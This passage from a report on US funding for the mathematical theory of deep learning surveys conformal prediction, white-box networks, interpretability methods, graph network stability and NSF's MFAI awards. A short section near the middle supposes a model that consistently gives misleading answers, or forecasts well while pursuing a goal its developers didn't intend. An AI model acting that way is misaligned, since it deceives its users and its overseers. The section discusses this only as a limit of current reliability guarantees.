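The experiments are encouraging but small. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and networks with larger p were more robust and slightly more accurate. But the units did not learn individual digits, so something other than the theorem must explain the improvement. In another test, the new units classified photographs using features from ResNet-152, a large image network. This is the closest the work comes to a modern model. Surviving an attack is also weaker evidence than a proof, because many earlier defenses failed once someone designed an attack against them. Min and Vidal acknowledge the THEORINET award.

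### Uncertainty

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors, rather than the model's own confidence, to estimate how far off its next prediction might be. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and there are 99 past sales that weren't in its training data. The method sorts the model's errors on these sales by size and takes the 90th smallest, say $20,000. Its range for the next house is then the model's predicted price plus or minus $20,000. If the next sale is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the range contains the true price 90 percent of the time.

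The model doesn't have to be good, since a bad one produces wider ranges. But the new case and the past ones must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a market crash breaks this assumption.

Emmanuel Candès, a THEORINET member at Stanford, found a way to do without it. The rule that Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* keeps adjusting the miss rate used to set the range:

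αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate in use at time t, and γ is the step size. errₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it contained it. A lower αₜ gives a wider range. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, so αₜ stays within bounds only if about one prediction in ten misses.

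αₜ has to stay within bounds, because the range becomes infinite if αₜ falls below 0, so the next prediction can't miss, and empty if it rises above 1, so the next prediction must miss. If αₜ starts at 0.1, the miss rate over T predictions is therefore within 91/T of the target, with no assumptions about the data. This bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.91 points after 10,000.

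Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock market volatility, using a standard econometric model that they refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. With a fixed miss rate, the ranges fell well short of 90 percent coverage for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage stayed near 90 percent, with deviations about as small as would be expected from chance alone. The four stocks in their main chart are ones where the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive rule also worked on the other eight they examined. They found that it also worked well in a second test, on county vote counts from the 2020 US presidential election.

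Long-run coverage guarantees nothing about a single case. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. Suppose every tenth patient at a clinic has a rare condition. Ranges that miss all of these patients and cover everyone else meet the 90 percent target exactly, so the rule would not correct them. A useless predictor can also meet the target by giving an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time.

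The method works with any model that produces numerical predictions, including a very large one. It needs the true answer after each prediction, which is easy to get for stock prices but much harder for a chatbot's advice. Neither test involves a large language model.

The link to MoDL money is uncertain. A follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), acknowledges NSF award DMS-2032014 and Simons award 814641. The NSF number isn't THEORINET's main one, but the Simons number is only two away from the Berkeley-led team's 814639, so these awards may well be Stanford's share of MoDL funding.

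### Interpretability

Yi Ma, a THEORINET member at Berkeley, worked on networks in which every layer has a known purpose. The best-known early example is ReduNet, which Chan, Yu, You, Ma and others (2021) presented in a paper of the same name. They chose an objective and derived the architecture from it, instead of choosing an architecture and training it.

The objective uses a measure of how spread out a set of features is. If Z contains the features of n examples, each a list of d numbers with a fixed length as a vector, then the coding rate is

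R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ)

This is roughly the number of bits per example that it takes to record the features with precision ε. The rate reduction is

ΔR = R(Z) − Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) R(Zⱼ)

where Zⱼ contains the nⱼ examples in class j. A high value means that the data as a whole are spread out but each class is compact.

For example, take two equally large classes, feature vectors with two coordinates and length 1, and ε = 0.1. If all the vectors point the same way, coding the whole set or either class alone takes 3.83 bits per example, so the rate reduction is zero. If the two classes point in perpendicular directions, coding the whole set takes 6.66 bits per example while each class still takes 3.83, so the rate reduction is 2.83 bits.

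ReduNet increases this quantity by gradient ascent on the features, and each step becomes a layer of the network. One part of the step pushes all the examples apart, and another pulls members of the same class together. The weights come directly from the data in one forward pass, without the usual training, although further training can fine-tune them. If shifting an image must not affect its class, the layers become convolutions, which image networks already used for practical reasons.

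The derivation explains what each layer is for, but it doesn't guarantee that the network classifies new inputs correctly. Early evidence on performance was limited. *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports experiments on "basic data sets" and expresses only a hope that the approach will extend to larger problems.

Ma's group later derived a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, from a similar objective that also rewards sparse features. In this model, called CRATE, one part of each layer compresses the features and the other makes them sparse. A larger version from 2024, CRATE-α, reached 85.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. This respectable result shows that white-box design doesn't have to mean poor performance. But CRATE learns its weights by ordinary training, so although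 the objective explains the form of a layer, researchers still have to find out what the trained layer has learned.

Bin Yu's group at Berkeley works with existing models. At the 2025 meeting, Yu described two methods for measuring how parts of a trained model or its input interact, Contextual Decomposition for Transformers (CD-T) and Spectral Explainer (SPEX). According to the Simons Foundation, the methods' targets include large language models.

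The phrase "not bad" illustrates an interaction. Suppose a model rates a review +1 with both words, −2 with only "bad," −0.5 with only "not," and 0 with neither. Adding the separate effects would give −2.5, so the interaction accounts for the other 3.5. Testing every combination of words quickly becomes impractical, since 20 words have more than a million combinations. SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few interactions matter and searching for those. CD-T follows the contribution of chosen parts through the layers of the network.

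Yu's group evaluated CD-T and SPEX by their faithfulness to the model and their ability to predict its output, among other measures. Because these tests are experimental, they don't guarantee that an explanation is complete. Still, both methods are more useful than ReduNet to someone who has to examine a language model now. The only evidence that MoDL funded them is a talk.

### Stability in graph neural networks

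Alejandro Ribeiro's group at the University of Pennsylvania studied graph neural networks, which make predictions about the nodes of a network, such as sensors or robots that communicate with each other. Each layer combines a node's value with those of its neighbors. Links may fail and nodes may be added after training, so it matters how much these changes affect the predictions.

Ribeiro's analysis breaks the values on a graph into patterns, much as one can break a sound into frequencies. Each pattern has a number, its eigenvalue, that determines how much a layer amplifies or weakens it. Ribeiro calls this dependence the layer's frequency response. When the graph changes, the eigenvalues shift, and the effect on the output depends on how steep the response is. The response's greatest steepness is called its Lipschitz constant.

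Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues of 5.0 and 5.1. To keep one and remove the other, the response has to go from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.1, so its slope must reach at least 10. If a few broken links shift the eigenvalues by 0.05, the response can change by 0.5. With a slope of 1, the same shift changes the response by at most 0.05, but the layer can barely distinguish the two patterns, and better training can't remove this tradeoff.

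The same constant determines whether a network trained on a small graph still works on a much larger one of the same kind. According to the Simons Foundation, both problems are worse for networks designed to distinguish patterns with large eigenvalues. This is plausible because a 1 percent change in all the links moves an eigenvalue of 10 ten times as far as an eigenvalue of 1. An engineer could use the result to limit the slope in advance and accept some loss of detail.

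Ribeiro extended the analysis to convolutional networks and other architectures that repeatedly apply the same operation. The bound concerns how much the output changes when the graph changes, so a network with a flat response can be very stable and still predict badly. Ribeiro did not apply the analysis to large language models in the talk.

### What the guarantees leave out

Each of these guarantees starts with a precisely defined property, such as an answer that stays the same for all inputs within a certain distance or a range that contains the truth nine times out of ten. Nobody has an equally precise definition of a general-purpose model's goals, and none of this work attempts one. A robustness guarantee, for instance, only requires the answer to stay the same, so a model that consistently gave misleading answers would satisfy it.

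Conformal prediction can track how often a model's forecasts are right, but a model may forecast well and still pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend. Yu's methods come closest to detecting such a goal, because they can show which parts of a request influenced an answer. However, they explain one answer at a time, and the model may behave differently on a request that nobody has examined.

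## How does NSF's Mathematical Foundations of AI program continue this work?

NSF announced its Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence program (MFAI) in May 2024. MFAI funds the same kind of theory as MoDL, but it covers all of AI and supports many small teams instead of two large ones. Provably reliable AI is one of its stated goals, though applicants can win funding without working on it. At least one line of research from the Berkeley-led collaboration has continued with MFAI funding.

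### From two large teams to many small ones

In 2021, a year after MoDL, NSF replaced the MoDL call with one for smaller teams, *SCALE MoDL*, where SCALE stands for "Stimulating Collaborative Advances Leveraging Expertise." NSF set aside $15 million for 15 to 20 awards of up to $1.2 million each, lasting up to three years. The Simons Foundation did not take part.

NSF explained that the first competition had attracted a wide range of approaches that were "better suited to smaller agile teams." It also wanted more researchers and students to work on deep learning theory. Few groups could afford the large computers and huge sets of labeled data needed to train a network reliably, and NSF hoped that better theory would let more people use the technology.

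In December 2021, NSF followed up with a public letter inviting proposals from researchers, *Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning and Related Areas (MoDL+)*. The letter had no budget of its own. Applicants sent their proposals to NSF's existing programs, met those programs' deadlines and put "MoDL:" in the title. A team needed only two disciplines, and social science could be one of them. The suggested topics were mostly those of SCALE MoDL, but NSF added reinforcement learning, uncertainty quantification, interpretability and reproducibility.

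MFAI brought back a dedicated budget. In its 2024 solicitation, *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, NSF listed MoDL, SCALE MoDL, TRIPODS and the machine learning theme of its AI Institutes among its earlier investments. It credited them with important advances but wrote that AI still rested on "a surprisingly limited mathematical foundation."

| | MoDL (2020) | SCALE MoDL (2021) | MFAI (2024) |
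|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | NSF and the Simons Foundation | NSF | NSF |
| Planned money | $10 million from NSF, up to $10 million from Simons | $15 million | Up to $8.5 million a year for new awards |
| Number of awards | 2 | 15 to 20 | Up to 15 in each of three competitions |
| Award size | Up to $10 million | Up to $1.2 million | $500,000 to $1.5 million |
| Length | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years | 3 years |
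| Disciplines | Mathematics, statistics, electrical engineering and theoretical computer science, all required | Mathematics or statistics, electrical engineering and computer science, all required | Mathematics or statistics, computer science, engineering and social science, as the project needs |
| Subject | Deep learning | Deep learning | AI in general, including foundation models |

A MoDL team could spend $2 million a year, while the largest MFAI awards provide $500,000 a year. Few awards can be that large, because the $8.5 million budget would pay for only five of them. At a webinar in June 2024, NSF told applicants to expect about eight to 15 awards a year. If NSF spent the whole budget, the average award would total roughly $570,000 to $1.1 million.

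However, NSF did not cut its own spending on theory. Three MFAI competitions at $8.5 million each would cost $25.5 million, about as much as NSF planned to contribute to MoDL and SCALE MoDL together.

The money per researcher may not have fallen much either. Divided equally, $2 million a year comes to about $180,000 for each of the eleven members of the Berkeley-led collaboration and $125,000 for each of THEORINET's sixteen. A $1 million MFAI award shared by three professors over three years comes to about $110,000 each per year. These averages are crude, since much of the money pays for students, postdocs and overhead. Still, the main loss seems to have been the large team, which could support things like the Berkeley-led collaboration's shared postdoc program and yearly summer school.

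### What else changed

Several NSF officers worked on both MoDL and MFAI. Tracy Kimbrel, Anthony Kuh and Christopher Stark handled inquiries about MoDL and were also contacts for MFAI when it started. The later list of contacts on NSF's program page, *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)*, omits all three but still includes three officers from SCALE MoDL. Stacey Levine, the first contact on that list, was also a contact for the MoDL+ letter and organized the September 2025 MoDL annual meeting with Bartlett and Vidal. According to the Simons Foundation, researchers from the smaller SCALE MoDL teams also attended the meeting.

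MFAI covers a much wider subject, including foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Some of the questions NSF listed were familiar from MoDL, including double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Others were newer, such as how a transformer learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

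MFAI's rules on who can take part are stricter in one respect, as everyone in a senior role on a team must have a research or teaching position at a US campus. Emmanuel Abbé in Lausanne, Amit Daniely in Jerusalem and Gitta Kutyniok in Munich, all members of the MoDL teams, would not qualify for these roles. Nor would people whose main job is at a company, which excludes most of those who build the largest models.

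For MFAI, NSF also added algebraic geometry, representation theory (which studies symmetries by representing them as matrices), formal logic and complexity theory to the areas of mathematics it suggested. Its lists for SCALE MoDL and MoDL+ had included geometry, topology, probability and several branches of analysis, but no algebra.

According to the Simons Foundation, THEORINET member Soledad Villar recalled in a talk at the 2025 meeting that NSF's officers had asked researchers in 2023 which areas of mathematics could help machine learning but were underused. The answer "across the board" was algebra. The 2024 MFAI solicitation recommended "untapped and under-explored mathematical constructs." The researchers' answer probably influenced the solicitation's list, but this is an inference from the timing.

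### The goal of provable reliability

In 2020, NSF mentioned reliability as one of several reasons for studying deep learning. In 2024, it made research toward "provably reliable, translational, general-purpose AI systems" one of MFAI's goals. That goal is very ambitious, given how narrow the MoDL teams' guarantees were.

The review criteria are less ambitious. Besides NSF's usual tests of scientific merit and benefit to society, reviewers consider two things:

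- whether the team has a convincing plan for working together, with expertise in all the necessary areas
- how clearly the proposal explains its mathematical and theoretical innovations

Reviewers can still credit reliability as a benefit to society. But a proposal with new mathematics and no reliability result could score well on both added criteria, while one that uses well-known mathematics to make a system safer might score poorly on the second.

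For MFAI, NSF also dropped a requirement that could have helped it judge the program's progress. NSF had asked MoDL applicants for an evaluation plan with clear measures of success, which reviewers had to assess. On evaluation, NSF asks about MFAI proposals only what it asks about all proposals, which is whether the plan includes a way to assess success. A full evaluation plan would be a burden for a team of three, but without one it is harder to tell whether the program is getting closer to provable reliability.

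### The first awards

The award closest to that goal went to David Chiang of the University of Notre Dame and provides $760,000 from August 2025 to July 2028. According to NSF's *Logic and the Theory of Neural Language Models*, Chiang is using mathematical logic to find out what large language models can and cannot compute. Some tasks may be possible at any scale, while others work at a small scale but are certain to fail at a larger one.

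Suppose a model checks whether every opening bracket in a computer program has a matching closing bracket. It might pass every test on short programs and still fail on long ones. A proof can rule this out, but tests can't, because there is always a longer program to try.

Chiang models this work on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which links logic to programming. A proof that A implies B corresponds to a program that turns data of type A into data of type B, so a result about proofs can become a result about programs. Chiang hopes to match parts of neural networks with parts of logic in the same way.

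If a result of this kind shows that no choice of weights lets a certain kind of network do a task, then every trained network of that kind will fail at it. A result showing that some choice of weights works is weaker evidence about trained networks, because training may not find those weights.

Another award, of $1 million, went to Hayden Schaeffer of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and to Abolfazl Hashemi and Kaushik Roy of Purdue University. They are studying why AI models memorize training data, which can reveal private information and may go along with poor performance on new inputs. The UCLA Department of Mathematics (2026) reports that the researchers want to define memorization precisely and develop indicators that can detect it during training with little computation.

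MoDL's results on interpolation don't settle this question. Even when overfitting is benign, a model given a training input returns the recorded answer, which could be a serious problem if that answer was someone's medical result.

A third project, on the theory of generative AI, has little to do with reliability. Zaid Harchaoui of the University of Washington received $600,000 for it, according to NSF's *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*, and Jelena Diakonikolas of Wisconsin–Madison received $200,000. They plan to analyze diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and to look for scaling laws that show how best to use a given amount of computing power. In the abstract, they promise greater capabilities and continued US leadership in AI, but NSF's fuller copy of the abstract doesn't mention reliability or safety.

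### A link to the Berkeley-led collaboration

Mikhail Belkin, a member of the Berkeley-led collaboration, has also worked with MFAI support. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) acknowledges an NSF grant labelled MFAI 2502258, but the acknowledgement doesn't establish who holds the grant. Award 2502259, worth up to $475,000, funds a project on how AI models learn features. Its NSF abstract mentions kernel methods, modular arithmetic and circulant structure, all of which appear in Belkin's work on grokking. The two halves of the UCLA and Purdue award also have consecutive numbers, so 2502258 and 2502259 are probably parts of one project, and Belkin probably leads one of them.

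The research began with MoDL funding. UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn* lists NSF and the Simons Foundation, through the Berkeley-led collaboration, among the funders of the *Science* paper that introduced Recursive Feature Machines, the kernel machines used in the group's grokking experiments.

The new paper describes a surprising way they can fail. The task is addition on a 61-hour clock. Each pair (a, b) has a mirror image (b, a) with the same sum, except for the 61 pairs in which both numbers are the same. Tomàs and colleagues trained the machine on the other 3,660 pairs and tested it on those 61, and it got all of them wrong.

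They then moved one randomly chosen pair from the training set to the test set, and accuracy jumped to 98 percent. The original training set contained the mirror image of every pair in it, and removing one pair broke that symmetry. When the group removed pairs together with their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero however many they removed.

The size of the effect depends on how the machine measures the similarity between two inputs. With another standard measure, moving 100 pairs raised accuracy to only 62 percent, and moving 200 raised it to 91 percent. The group found the same pattern in other arithmetic operations. The evidence is experimental, and nobody has proved that a symmetrical training set must cause this failure.

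Developers usually choose their test examples at random, and the machine learns the task perfectly when the data is split that way. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model can handle a whole category of inputs that was missing from its training data. These experiments don't address whether large neural networks have the same weakness.

### After the October 2026 deadline

MFAI's third and last scheduled deadline was October 9, 2026. According to NSF, Grants.gov, the US government's site for grant opportunities, archived the program's listing on November 8. This looks routine because it came exactly 30 days after the deadline. It is not evidence that NSF canceled anything, since the solicitation never included a deadline after 2026. NSF tries to answer applicants within six months, which would be by about April 2027. Awards from the first competition run until 2028.

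It is less clear whether NSF will hold another MFAI competition. Its new general call for mathematics, *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs (MPS MathSci)*, covers fields such as algebra, topology and statistics, but NSF has not presented it as a replacement for MFAI. NSF could still direct AI theorists to programs like these, as it did with the MoDL+ letter after SCALE MoDL.

NSF also continues to fund larger groups through its AI Institutes. In August 2025, it renewed the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning at the University of Texas at Austin, one of five institutes to receive new funding (Davidson, 2025, *UT to Lead the Next Gen of AI*).

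The closest successor to a MoDL team is the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which the Simons Foundation started without NSF in 2025. It has 17 members, led by Surya Ganguli of Stanford. The foundation gives collaborations of this type up to $2 million a year, the same as a MoDL team, for four years and possibly three more, which could total $14 million. Unlike an MFAI team, this one has members based in Canada, Germany, Switzerland and Taiwan.

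The members take a different approach, however. They want to study AI as a complex physical system, using methods from physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience, according to the Pehlevan Group's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025). None of them belonged to either MoDL team. The groups still have some contact, since Andrea Montanari of the Berkeley-led collaboration is listed as a speaker in the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation Annual Meeting*.

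### Did the lack of theory hold AI back?

In May 2024, NSF justified MFAI partly by predicting that gaps in the foundations of AI would "soon limit advances in machine learning" if nobody dealt with them properly. It added that more computing power and experiments alone looked increasingly unlikely to be enough.

So far, the forecast has been wrong about capabilities. AI systems have improved rapidly since 2024 even though the gaps remain. Chiang's 2025 abstract describes large language models as "poorly understood," and the UCLA announcement uses the same words about memorization. Researchers seeking money for theory have a reason to emphasize what is missing, but the MoDL results also stop far short of explaining these models. MFAI can't have contributed much, because its first grants only began in August 2025. Even the abstract for Harchaoui's project describes developers using "brute-force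 scale" to surpass human experts on benchmarks.

The longer AI progresses without the missing theory, the weaker the argument that it needs that theory to advance. The forecast could still prove correct, though, because "soon" has no fixed date.

NSF also argued that concerns about AI's risks and social consequences "can only be addressed" through advances in the mathematical foundations. AI's rapid progress doesn't refute this argument, but "only" is too strong, since developers can also reduce risks by testing their models and limiting what the models can access. Still, tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try, and the experiments on clock arithmetic show how much a random test can miss. MFAI is therefore better justified by the need for reliability than by the need to keep AI progress going.
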